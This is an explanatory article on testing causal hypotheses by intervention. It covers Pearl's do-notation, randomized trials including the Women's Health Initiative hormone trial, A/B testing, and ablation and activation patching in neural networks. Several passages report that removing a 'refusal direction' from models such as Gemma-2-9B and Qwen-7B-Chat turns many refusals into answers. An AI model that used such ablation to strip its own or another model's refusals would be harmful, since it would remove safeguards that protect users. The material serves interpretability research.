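# Testing causal hypotheses by intervention when finding them is expensive

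## What is a causal hypothesis, and how does an intervention test it?

A causal hypothesis is a claim that changing one thing would change another, and in what way. Examples are "Taking vitamin C improves health" and "This pattern of numbers inside a chatbot's neural network makes the chatbot refuse requests." The usual test is an intervention, in which an experimenter sets the supposed cause, so that its usual causes no longer determine its value, and checks whether the supposed effect changes as predicted.

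Finding such a hypothesis can take much more work than testing it. It can take researchers months to trace a neural network's behavior to some part of its internals, but once someone has named the part, switching it off and rerunning the network may take seconds. People who study and oversee AI systems would like to take advantage of this difference, so they need to know what a quick test can establish and how it can mislead them.

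### Observing a variable and setting it

*Causal Inference*, a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes predicting a person's health given that they take vitamin C from predicting their health if somebody gives them vitamin C. The answers can differ because people who buy vitamins may also be richer, and money helps with health in other ways. Wealth would then be a confounder, a common cause that makes two things vary together even if neither affects the other.

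The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer. Low air pressure moves the needle and also brings storms, so the needle can be used to forecast storms. But pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause a storm.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a notation for the difference. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, writes P(Y = y | X = x) for the probability of an outcome among the cases where X happens to have the value x. P(Y = y | do(X = x)) is the probability of that outcome if an experimenter forced X to the value x in every case. Where a confounder is at work, the two generally come apart:

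P(Y = y | do(X = x)) ≠ P(Y = y | X = x)

For the barometer, the left side is the ordinary chance of a storm, while the right side is much higher. Pearl makes this precise by treating the world as a list of equations, each of which computes one variable from its direct causes. The operation do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. Setting the needle this way removes the link from air pressure to the needle but keeps the link from air pressure to the storm.

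More records of needle readings and storms would not help, because they contain no information about what would happen if somebody moved the needle. Pearl concludes that statistics alone cannot detect confounding, and that any causal conclusion from observation rests on some causal assumption that the observations cannot test. An experiment avoids much of this problem. In studies of people, researchers usually assign the treatment at random, while in a neural network they can overwrite the number whose effect they are testing.

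The intervention has to be "surgical", the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's word for an intervention that can affect the outcome only through the variable it sets. For example, giving patients an inert drug can speed their recovery because they expect it to work, even though the drug itself does nothing.

### What an experimenter can set inside a language model

Current language models are mostly transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). One run from input to output is a forward pass. For each token, the network passes a list of numbers, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and other units process each token's numbers separately. The numbers that a layer, head or other unit outputs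 on a given input are its activation. At the end, the network gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, that is higher for likelier tokens. Experimenters often measure an effect as a change in one logit, or in the difference between two, such as the logit for "True" minus the logit for "False".

Many hypotheses concern a direction, which is a fixed pattern across the numbers of the residual stream. An activation can contain more or less of it. The experimenter can remove the direction by subtracting however much of it is present, or add a chosen amount. The later layers then compute from the altered numbers. This is almost literally Pearl's do() operation, and Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) use his notation in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*. They measure a part's effect as the output on a normal run minus the output on a run where do() has set the part to another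 value.

### Does the direction cause refusal, or register the topic?

Mueller and colleagues use refusal to show why this matters. A model may decline a request because of an internal concept of toxicity, or because of something superficial that often accompanies toxic requests, such as the mention of a demographic group. The first kind of model is much more likely to behave well on new requests.

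Suppose researchers give a model 1,000 prompts, and it refuses 500 and answers 500. Inside the model, they find a direction that is active on 90% of the refused prompts and 10% of the answered ones. This could come about in at least two ways.

The driver hypothesis is that the direction causes refusal. If so, the model refuses 90% of the time when the direction is active and, for unrelated reasons, 10% of the time when it is not. The topic hypothesis is that the direction only indicates that a prompt is about a particular topic, say weapons. Half the prompts are about weapons. If this hypothesis is right, the weapons topic activates the direction and separately makes the model refuse 90% of the time, compared with 10% for other topics. The topic is then a confounder, like air pressure.

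| | Driver hypothesis | Topic hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, direction active | 450 | 450 |
| Refused, direction inactive | 50 | 50 |
| Answered, direction active | 50 | 50 |
| Answered, direction inactive | 450 | 450 |
| Refusals after switching the direction off on all prompts | 100 | 500 |
| Refusals after switching the direction on for all prompts | 900 | 500 |

The first four rows are identical, and their proportions would stay the same with a million prompts, but the last two rows are far apart. A result in between, such as a drop from 500 refusals to 300, would suggest that the direction carries part of the influence and another route carries the rest.

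*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, August 2026) reports a real experiment of this kind, in which Meta's Llama-3.3-70B received 100 prompts that conflicted mildly with its trained values. On 42 of them, the model asked a clarifying question instead of answering. A probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) on the residual stream predicted which prompts would get the question before the model had written a word. Its accuracy was 0.87, where chance is 0.5. But a probe on a tiny Llama model that had never produced these responses reached 0.72. Some of the first probe's accuracy evidently came from detecting that certain prompts are ambiguous, which is a version of the topic hypothesis.

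Jalal-Kamali therefore intervened on the model. On 50 test prompts, the unmodified model asked its clarifying question 40% of the time. Pushing the residual stream against the direction lowered that to 0%, and pushing along it raised it to 86%, with the rate rising at every step in between. Removing the direction reduced the number of prompts on which the model asked from 21 of 50 to 9 in one half of the data, and from 23 of 50 to 5 in the other. To check whether any damage to the network would do the same, a random direction was removed instead, which left the counts at 19 and 23. This changed the wording of most answers but had little effect on how often the model asked its question.

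The same kind of test can refute a plausible hypothesis. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a stage of training at which a small language model scores below chance on a task. A direction in the model's activations separated prompts with a repetition from prompts without one, and looked like a possible source of the error. If it was, removing more of it should have improved performance, but performance consistently got worse.

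A probe's direction can also mix things the model uses with things it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe that reads truthfulness from the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B and broke it down into features, smaller directions that a separate network had learned to pick out. They ranked the features by their alignment with the probe, and again by how strongly the model's "True" minus "False" gap responded to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing shared features flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%, differences that the probe's accuracy would not have revealed.

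### Why finding and checking are different tasks

Finding a causal hypothesis means searching a space of candidates. In Llama-3.3-70B, the residual stream has 8,192 numbers per token and passes through 80 layers, which makes about 655,000 numbers per token that could be the cause. Directions are combinations of these numbers, so there are infinitely many. A hypothesis can also be that a set of parts works together, and just 100 attention heads can form about 10^30 different sets. Once someone has named a candidate, checking it only requires deriving one prediction from it and running the network with and without the intervention.

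The search for a hypothesis can be quick. Jalal-Kamali's direction came from subtracting one average activation from another, which takes very little computation. But this was possible only after a study of 4,080 responses from six models had revealed a behavior to explain. The gap in hours or money between finding a hypothesis and testing it varies a lot from case to case.

Some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve, as Jason Wei discusses in his essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Other tasks take longer to verify than to propose a solution for, and Wei includes many scientific hypotheses among them. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

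The difficulty in that last example applies to many causal claims about the world, but not to hypotheses about neural networks. An experimenter can run a network twice on the same prompt, changing only one number, and see the effect without a long wait. Wei also notes that preparation can improve the asymmetry by making answers easier to check, as when someone writes an answer key before an exam. A set of test prompts and working code for interventions serve the same purpose here.

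This appeals to people who oversee AI systems because an AI system can propose explanations of a model's behavior faster than any person could retrace the reasoning. If an intervention can check each proposal, the overseer doesn't have to trust the proposer or be able to find the explanation alone. The essay focuses on training. Under its "verifier's law", how easily AI can learn a task depends on how verifiable the task is. A task is more verifiable if it has an objective answer and if checks are quick, can run in bulk, allow answers to be ranked, and track actual quality. For causal hypotheses, the last condition is the least certain to hold. A system rewarded for passing a test will learn to pass it, which helps only to the extent that the hypotheses that pass are correct.

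### Necessary, sufficient and right

A part is necessary for a behavior if removing it eliminates or mostly eliminates the behavior. It is sufficient if adding it produces the behavior on inputs where the behavior would not otherwise occur. The philosopher David Lewis's 1973 definition of causal dependence, which Mueller and colleagues take as their starting point, requires both, meaning that the effect would have happened with the cause and would not have happened without it. In experiments, a part often meets only one of these conditions.

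In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls refusal, so that removing it reduces refusals of harmful requests and adding it makes a model refuse harmless ones. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed eleven directions, each from a different category of prompt that a model might decline, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. They tested these on harmful and harmless prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each. Adding any one of the eleven to Gemma-2-9B raised refusals to 92% or more on both sets, so each direction was sufficient to cause refusal. Removing any one of them turned at most 14% of the model's refusals of harmful prompts into answers, while removing a direction computed from a mix of all eleven categories turned 81%. The results differed in Qwen-7B-Chat,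 where removing the strongest single-category direction turned 73.5% of refusals into answers.

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) similarly reports that adding a direction reliably switches a model's output to another language, but removing it does not fully erase the language's identity from the model.

Showing that a part is both necessary and sufficient doesn't show that the whole explanation is right. *When Observation Beats Experiment*, an essay on experimental method, imagines a strain of purple rats whose color researchers suspect is caused by chemical X. Suppose a rat is purple whenever its amounts of X and Y add up to at least 10. Ordinary rats have 3 of each, while the purple strain has 3 of X and 9 of Y. When the researchers suppress X in the purple rats, the total drops from 12 to 9 and the color goes away. When they raise X to 8 in ordinary rats, the total rises to 11 and the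 rats turn purple. Both experiments succeed, even though the purple strain has a normal amount of X and is purple because of its extra Y.

If the hypothesis was that these rats are purple because they have too much X, the test has passed a wrong hypothesis, which is a false acceptance. Measuring X in the rats would catch the error. The refusal direction also has to be measured, which is why the correlation is still useful. Switching the direction on and off shows that it can cause refusal. Its activity on 90% of refused prompts, and on few others, is part of the evidence that it does so when nobody intervenes.

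The opposite error is a false refutation, in which a test leads researchers to reject a correct hypothesis. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates this with a two-number example. Suppose a layer stores the same fact y twice, as (y, y), and a probe finds the first copy. To test the hypothesis that the model needs the fact, a researcher deletes what the probe found, leaving (0, y). If the later layers use the second copy, performance does not change, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the fact was irrelevant. Jiang recommends training a new probe on the altered activations before interpreting the result. In small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones, the new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case Jiang checked, which showed that the deletion had not removed the information.

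## What does a randomized experiment establish about the world?

An experimenter can rerun a neural network with and without an intervention, but can't do the same with a patient. Someone who takes a drug this year can't also go without it this year, so one of the two results needed for the comparison is always missing. Randomized experiments compare groups instead, so their results are facts about groups.

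### Potential outcomes

In *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (1923, partly translated into English by Dabrowska and Speed in 1990), Jerzy Splawa-Neyman, later known as Jerzy Neyman, gave every plot of land a "potential yield" for each crop variety a farmer might sow there. The farmer sows one variety per plot, and so learns only one of its possible yields. Rubin's *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (1974) extended this approach to studies without random assignment. Statisticians now call the possible results under each treatment "potential outcomes".

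For person k, write Y_k(1) for the outcome with a treatment and Y_k(0) for the outcome without it. The average effect over N people is

τ = (1/N) Σ [Y_k(1) − Y_k(0)]

Suppose an experimenter picks n of the N people at random for treatment. Let T_k be 1 if person k is among them and 0 if not. The mean outcome in the treated group is (1/n) Σ T_k Y_k(1). Everyone has the same chance n/N of treatment, whatever their potential outcomes, so the expected value of that mean is

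(1/n) Σ (n/N) Y_k(1) = (1/N) Σ Y_k(1)

The expected mean of the treated group is the average outcome if everybody took the treatment. Likewise, the expected mean of the untreated group is the average outcome if nobody did. Subtracting the second from the first gives the average effect, τ, so the difference between the group means is an unbiased estimate of τ.

The derivation depends on replacing T_k with the constant n/N. If people choose whether to take the treatment, their chances of taking it vary and may be related to how they would have fared without it. The expected difference between the groups is then roughly the effect on those who took the treatment, plus the gap that would have existed between the groups if nobody had taken it. This gap is the confounding, which came from wealth in the vitamin C example.

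An unbiased estimate can still be far off. Suppose four patients would be ill for 2, 4, 6 and 8 days without treatment, and a drug shortens each illness by one day. An experimenter who treats two of them at random will see one of six equally likely differences between the treated and untreated means: −5, −3, −1, −1, 1 or 3 days. These average exactly −1, the true effect, but in two of the six cases the drug looks harmful.

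The British statistician Ronald Fisher, who also worked on crops in the 1920s, made random assignment a practical rule and gave a second reason for it. If a treatment has no effect on anyone, each person would have had the same outcome in the other group. The experimenter can then calculate the difference between the groups that every other possible assignment would have produced, and see how unusual the observed difference is. This requires no theory of how soils or patients vary, because the only chance involved is in the random assignment.

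### How many people it takes

Suppose 1,000 people take a placebo and 1,000 take a drug, and 10% of the first group and 7% of the second have a heart attack. The estimated effect is 3 percentage points. Its standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000 + 0.07 × 0.93 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0125

or about 1.25 points. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so it runs from about 0.6 to 5.4 points. Fisher's calculation gives a similar verdict: if the drug did nothing, only about 2% of the possible assignments would produce a gap this large in either direction. The drug very probably prevents some heart attacks. But it may prevent one for every 18 people treated or one for every 180, and a doctor would care a lot about which.

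To plan a trial, researchers choose the smallest effect d that they want to be able to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the two event rates. A drop from 10% to 7% takes about 1,350 people per group. A drop from 10% to 8.5% takes about 5,850. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the sample, because d is squared. With 1,000 per group, researchers would detect a true 3-point effect about two times in three, and a true 1.5-point effect only about one time in five. A null result from a trial that size is weak evidence against a small effect.

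### Hormones and heart disease

US prescriptions for menopausal hormones rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, according to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*. The drugs relieve hot flashes, but many doctors also thought they protected the heart, and a good deal of data supported that view. A 1998 pooled analysis of observational studies estimated that women taking estrogen with progestin, a second hormone, developed coronary heart disease at about two-thirds the rate of other women (a relative risk of 0.66).

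The Nurses' Health Study was among the largest of these studies. It began in 1976 with 121,700 nurses, who filled in a questionnaire every two years. Grodstein, Manson and colleagues, in *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention* (2000), followed 70,533 of them after menopause. Adjusting only for age, they found a relative risk of 0.54 for current hormone users. Adjusting for weight, smoking, blood pressure, diabetes and other risk factors raised it to 0.61, mainly because users were leaner and smoked less, and adding diet, vitamins, aspirin and exercise raised it to 0.64. The effect seemed to remain after adjustment for every confounder anyone had thought to measure.

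Between 1993 and 1998, the Women's Health Initiative (WHI) randomly assigned 16,608 women at 40 US clinics to a daily tablet of estrogen plus progestin or to a placebo. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) reported more heart disease among the women on hormones.

| | Nurses' Health Study | WHI trial |
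|---|---|---|
| Women | 70,533 | 16,608 |
| Who decided on treatment | The women and their doctors | A random draw |
| Age at entry | 30 to 55 in 1976, followed from menopause | 50 to 79, average 63 |
| Coronary events | 1,258 | 286 |
| Heart disease, estrogen plus progestin against none | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.85) | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.63) |
| Stroke, estrogen plus progestin against none | 1.45 (1.10 to 1.92) | 1.41 (1.07 to 1.85) |

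The trial's figures are hazard ratios, which compare how often events occur over time and can be read much like relative risks. The absolute harm was small, at 7 extra cases of heart disease per 10,000 women per year. The trial's safety board stopped it after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5, mainly because of breast cancer. According to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025), prescriptions then fell sharply among women of all ages.

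The evidence that hormones cause heart disease was weaker than that reaction suggests. The investigators had looked at the accumulating data ten times, which made a striking result more likely to appear by chance. After they corrected for this, the interval for heart disease widened to between 0.85 and 1.97, which includes no effect. But even its lower end is well above 0.64, so the trial was still strong evidence against the large protection that observational studies had led doctors to expect.

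Many women also stopped taking their tablets, 42% in the hormone group and 38% in the placebo group. The main analysis kept every woman in her original group, which preserves the randomized comparison but dilutes any effect of the drug. When the investigators dropped women from the count six months after they stopped taking their tablets as directed, the hazard ratio for heart disease rose to 1.51. Randomization no longer protects that comparison from bias, because women don't stop taking their tablets at random.

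It is also unclear what went wrong in the nurses' data. The two studies agree almost exactly on stroke, but if hormone users were simply healthier people, the same bias should have hidden that risk too. Timing seems to explain much of the conflict over heart disease. In the trial's first year, 43 women on hormones and 23 on placebo developed heart disease, the largest excess of the first four years. Grodstein and colleagues classified each nurse by what she had reported at the start of each two-year period, so a nurse who began hormones soon after one questionnaire and had a heart attack before the next counted as a non-user.

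Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (2008), reanalyzed the Nurses' Health Study as if it had been a trial, following women from when they could have started treatment. According to the summary of their result in *Probing the Pre-diagnostic Phase of Parkinson's Disease in Population-Based Studies*, differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely account for the gap between the two studies.

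### Does the result hold for younger women?

Later analyses cast doubt on the 2002 report's view that its results were likely to apply to healthy women across the trial's age range. *Postmenopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease by age* (Rossouw and colleagues, 2007) combined this trial with a second WHI trial, which had tested estrogen alone in 10,739 women without a uterus. The hazard ratio for heart disease was 0.76 (interval 0.50 to 1.16) among women less than ten years past menopause, 1.10 at ten to 19 years, and 1.28 at 20 years or more. The trend across the groups did not meet the researchers' own standard for significance. NEJM Clinician adds that the trend came mainly from the trial of estrogen alone, so it provides little evidence about the combined tablet. The risk of stroke was higher with hormone therapy regardless of time since menopause.

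Rossouw, Aragaki and colleagues returned to the question in *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Diseases in Women With Vasomotor Symptoms* (2025), looking only at women with hot flashes or night sweats. Shaughnessy, summarizing the study for family doctors, gives a hazard ratio for cardiovascular disease of 0.85 (interval 0.53 to 1.35) for women in their fifties and 1.31 (0.90 to 1.90) for women in their sixties. An editors' note quoted by I.M. Matters (2025) called this the best available evidence that treating such symptoms doesn't raise the risk for women in their fifties but raises it substantially for women in their seventies. The claim about women in their fifties is generous, because the interval for that group is compatible with both nearly halving the risk and raising it by a third.

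On November 10, 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked manufacturers to remove heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxed warning, the most prominent warning on a drug label. Its main argument was that the WHI women averaged 63, while US women reach menopause at 51 on average and usually seek treatment around then. For pills and other products that act on the whole body, the information on heart disease and breast cancer stays elsewhere in the label. The new text also advises considering treatment for women under 60 or within ten years of menopause. The FDA approved the first six new labels in February 2026, as The ASCO Post reported.

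When it announced those approvals, the FDA went further and said that randomized studies had shown lower mortality among women who start hormones early. In the 2007 analysis, the hazard ratio for death was 0.70 for women in their fifties, but the trend across ages was not statistically significant. None of this justifies a return to prescribing hormones to protect the heart. A 2024 review in JAMA concluded that the WHI trials support hormones for treating bothersome symptoms in early menopause, but not for preventing chronic disease.

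Observational data have again linked hormone therapy to less heart disease. In September 2026, researchers who had followed women with hot flashes for 20 years reported 22% less cardiovascular disease among those who started hormones around menopause, according to VCU Health. HealthDay's *Hormone therapy for menopause might have heart health benefits* (2026) reports their warning that nobody should start treatment only for the heart until there are more studies. That seems right, since these women also chose their own treatment.

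### Where randomized tests really are cheap

The WHI needed thousands of women and several years, but a large website can run a randomized experiment in days. In an A/B test, the site shows each visitor one of two versions at random and compares what the visitors do. These tests still need large samples. If 5% of visitors buy something, detecting a rise to 5.25% takes about 120,000 visitors per version by the formula above, and a busy site gets that many in a morning.

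Because these tests are so cheap, companies have run enough of them to know how often a plausible idea works. Ron Kohavi and colleagues reported in *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (2009) that only about a third of the ideas tested there improved the measure they were designed to improve. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer's *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (2022) gives further success rates: about 15% at Microsoft's search engine Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% for search at Airbnb. Professionals had thought these ideas worth building. The low rates partly reflect how well tuned the products already were, so they don't give the success rate of causal hypotheses in general.

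People also miss good ideas. In *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (2017), Kohavi and Thomke describe a Bing employee who suggested changing the way ads displayed their headlines. Managers gave the idea low priority, and nobody worked on it for more than six months, until an engineer spent a few days building it and ran a test. The change raised revenue by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone.

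A low success rate also makes a passed test less convincing. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ideas work and the other 900 do nothing. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, about 80 of the working ideas pass. At the usual threshold, 2.5% of the useless ideas, or about 22, also pass. So about 22% of the ideas that pass do nothing, even though every test was properly randomized. At Airbnb's 8% success rate, the share is 26%. Repeating each winning test would catch most of these false positives.

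### What a clean trial leaves open

Doctors thought hormones would protect the heart by improving cholesterol. In the WHI trial, LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, had fallen by 12.7% more in the hormone group than in the placebo group after a year, but heart disease didn't fall. Because participants were assigned at random, the trial could show the tablet's effect on each measure separately. It couldn't show how the tablet affected the heart, or which of its two hormones was responsible.

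A trial also can't identify the people the treatment helped. In the example with event rates of 10% and 7%, the drug may have saved 3% of people from a heart attack and harmed nobody, or it may have saved 10% and caused heart attacks in a different 7%. Both possibilities produce the same data, because we never see both of a person's potential outcomes. Neyman encountered this problem in 1923. The exact standard error of a comparison between two crop varieties depends on how strongly their yields on the same plot are correlated, which can't be observed because each plot grows only one variety. Neyman advised assuming a perfect correlation, which may make the stated error too large.

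Applying a trial's result to other people takes a further assumption, because random assignment makes the two groups in the trial comparable with each other but not with people outside it. If the effect varies with some characteristic, such as years since menopause, the average depends on who took part. The 2007 WHI analysis estimated 6 fewer cases of heart disease per 10,000 women per year in the group nearest menopause, 4 more in the middle group and 17 more in the oldest. By these estimates, the same drug would lead to 5 more cases in a population with equal numbers from each group, but 6 fewer in one made up only of recently menopausal women.

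This reweighting works only if women in the trial responded like other women at the same stage, and if years since menopause is the characteristic that matters. The trial can't confirm either assumption. Rohrer, Schmukle and McElreath (2022) complain in *The only thing that can stop bad causal inference* that psychologists often leave such assumptions unstated when they apply laboratory results to the real world, and list the possible problems afterward.

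### Do experiments confirm better than observation?

Most scientists would say that experiments provide better evidence than observations, and some philosophers have gone much further. Ian Hacking held that astronomy isn't a natural science, because astronomers can't create the phenomena they study. In *Observations, Experiments, and Arguments for Epistemic Superiority in Scientific Methodology*, Boyd and Matthiessen (2023) set out and argue against more careful versions of this view.

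Adrian Currie and Arnon Levy argue that experiments are superior because they give the experimenter control. An experimenter can isolate an object, change only the property of interest, and repeat the procedure at will, which produces enough detailed data to distinguish between similar hypotheses. Samir Okasha argues from probability. To test whether all Fs are G, an experimenter makes something F and checks whether it is G. If the generalization is uncertain, a positive result must raise its probability, whereas merely coming across something that is both F and G may not.

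Boyd and Matthiessen reply that an observer can do what Okasha describes without manipulating anything. An ornithologist can pick out a bird already known to be F and then check whether it is G. Okasha accepts the example but calls it a rudimentary experiment. Boyd and Matthiessen point out that by that standard, nearly all scientific observation is experiment. On control, they note that cosmic rays arrive more often than any laboratory could produce them, so physicists who only watch still get plenty of repetitions. Interference can also destroy what a researcher wants to study, as it would have with Dian Fossey's gorillas. They see no reason why data from physical manipulation should count for more than observational data of equal detail, relevance and quantity.

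They are probably right on that narrow point. Deriving the average effect requires a chance of treatment that is unrelated to the potential outcomes, and either a scientist or a public lottery can supply it. But the equality they imagine is hard to achieve. The nurses' data were plentiful and detailed but lacked a known reason why some women took hormones and others didn't. An observer has to argue for such a reason, which a random draw supplies by design.

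*Concordance of Results from Randomized and Observational Analyses within the Same Study* cites systematic reviews that found generally good agreement between randomized and observational studies, although in one comparison the estimated odds ratios differed by more than 50% for 62% of topics. Shadish, Clark and Steiner (2008) pointed out that such comparisons are confounded, because the studies also differ in their participants, measurements and settings. They therefore randomly assigned students either to an experiment that randomly placed them in mathematics or vocabulary training, or to a version in which they chose their training. Statistical adjustment removed 84 to 94% of the bias from letting students choose when it used a rich set of measurements taken beforehand, but it did poorly when it used only sex, age, marital status and ethnicity. Shadish and colleagues could tell which set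 of measurements worked better only because they had the randomized results for comparison.

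## How do ablation and activation patching test a claim about one part of a network?

Researchers who alter part of a neural network can see the outcome with and without the change for every prompt, which doctors running a drug trial can't do for every patient. But the researchers still have to choose what replaces the part's normal activation, and that choice determines which claim they are testing.

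### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Ablation removes a part's contribution by overwriting its activation and then running the rest of the network. The new value can be zero, the part's average activation over a reference set of prompts (mean ablation), or its activation on another, randomly chosen prompt (resampling ablation).

Suppose an attention head outputs 5 on prompts whose answer is Paris and 7 on prompts whose answer is Rome, and the two kinds are equally common. The next layer subtracts 6, so a negative result favors Paris and a positive one favors Rome. On a Paris prompt, the three ablations do quite different things:

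| Ablation | Head's output | After subtracting 6 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | −1 | Paris |
| Zero | 0 | −6 | Paris, six times as strongly |
| Mean | 6 | 0 | No preference |
| Resampling | 5 or 7 | −1 or +1 | Paris or Rome, with equal chance |

Zero ablation tests whether the network depends on anything the head outputs, including a constant that later layers rely on. Here, removing that constant makes the network more confident. Mean ablation tests whether the network depends on the information that varies across the reference prompts. Resampling tests much the same claim using values that the head really outputs, but it is harsher because a wrong value can push the network toward a wrong answer. A hypothesis that the head plays no role in choosing the city predicts no change under mean or resampling ablation, but makes no prediction about zero ablation.

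Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show the same problem in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program rather than trained. At each position, the transformer outputs the proportion of x's among the characters so far. One connection feeds the input to an attention head, which uses it only to tell the tokens' positions. These positions are the same for every input, so resampling changes nothing and the connection looks irrelevant. Zero ablation removes the position information, so the connection looks essential. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic search methods, all based on resampling, against the list of connections that matter under zero ablation, and none recovered the full list. When Miller and colleagues tested versions of the methods that ablate connections against the list that matters under resampling,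 all three scored perfectly.

Sometimes the choice of replacement values makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines heads that help a model learn "off-by-one addition", in which every sum is 1 too high, from examples in its prompt. Off-by-one accuracy fell to 0%, and the model did ordinary addition 100% of the time, whether the heads were ablated with zeros, averages or values tailored to each prompt.

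### Activation patching, step by step

In activation patching, the researcher chooses the other prompt deliberately, so that it differs from the first in one relevant respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If the first is the clean prompt and the second the corrupted one, the test goes as follows:

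1. Run the network on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one part's activation with the value saved from the clean run. The later layers compute from the altered value.
4. Read out how far the output has moved back toward "Paris".

The readout is often the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Suppose this difference is 4 on the clean run, −1 on the corrupted run and 2 on the patched run. The normalized score is

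(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (4 − (−1)) = 3/5 = 60%

So copying one activation closed 60% of the gap between the two runs. A score of 0% means the copied value had no effect on the readout, and a negative score means it pushed the output further toward "Rome".

Patching can only detect parts whose activations differ between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre locates parts that deal with the landmark. Translating the prompt into Italian would locate parts that deal with language, and changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" would locate parts that select which fact to recall. None of these pairs would reveal a part that only represents that the answer is a place, because that part does the same thing in both runs. This selectivity makes patching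 more precise than ablation, but a low score may only mean that the prompts did not differ in what the part deals with.

### Why the direction matters

A researcher can also copy the corrupted value into the clean run and measure how much of the correct behavior is lost. Researchers call this "noising", and they call copying clean values into a corrupted run "denoising". If noising a part lowers the logit difference from 4 to 2, it removes (4 − 2)/5, or 40%, of the gap.

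It is tempting to treat the two directions as the same test run backward. Suppose parts A and B both feed into C, which determines the output. A and B are 1 on the clean run and 0 on the corrupted run. C could combine them in several ways:

| Value of C | A AND B | A OR B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run with clean A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
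| Clean run with corrupted A | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With an AND gate, copying the clean A into the corrupted run (denoising) restores nothing, because B is still 0. Copying the corrupted A into the clean run (noising) breaks the output completely. With an OR gate, denoising A restores the output completely, while noising A does no damage, because B is still 1. Patching B instead of A gives the same results. Denoising alone would therefore miss both inputs of the AND gate, and noising alone would miss both inputs of the OR gate.

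Denoising thus tests whether a part's clean value is sufficient to restore the behavior when everything else is corrupted, while noising tests whether it is necessary when everything else is clean. Each of the OR gate's two inputs scores 100% under denoising, so the scores add up to 200% and can't be read as each part's share of the behavior.

Denoising can also make earlier parts look unimportant. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by producing "Prize". Copying the neuron's clean value into a run on random words is enough to restore "Prize", because that value already reflects the head's output. Restoring only the head has no effect, since the neuron also needs "Peace". Noising shows that both the head and the neuron matter.

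*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the asymmetry between noising and denoising to work out how parts combine. It searches for important connections with each method. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to sums. Most automatic searches use only noising, so they tend to miss alternatives that can stand in for each other. The two searches must be about equally strict, or some sums will be mislabeled as AND or OR gates. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the same scheme.

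### Path patching tests a connection

Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of the patched part. If patching head A changes the output, A may affect the output directly or through a later head B. Path patching separates these possibilities by letting the change reach only one chosen receiver.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the technique in *Interpretability in the Wild*. To test a connection from a sender head to a receiver, they first run the original prompt and an altered one, and save the activations from both. In a third run, on the original prompt, they set the sender to its value from the altered prompt, hold every other head at its original value, and record what the receiver would compute. In a fourth run, they insert only that recorded value into the receiver and let everything after it run normally. The change in the final output measures the connection.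 The sender's effect can't have reached the receiver through another head, because the other heads were frozen, but it can have passed through the MLPs, the units that process each token separately. The connection is therefore "direct" only in the sense that it doesn't pass through another head.

In path patching, the receiver can be a single input of an attention head. Of a head's three inputs, the queries and keys together determine which tokens it attends to, and the values determine what it copies from them. The method can therefore test a claim as specific as that one head affects which tokens another attends to.

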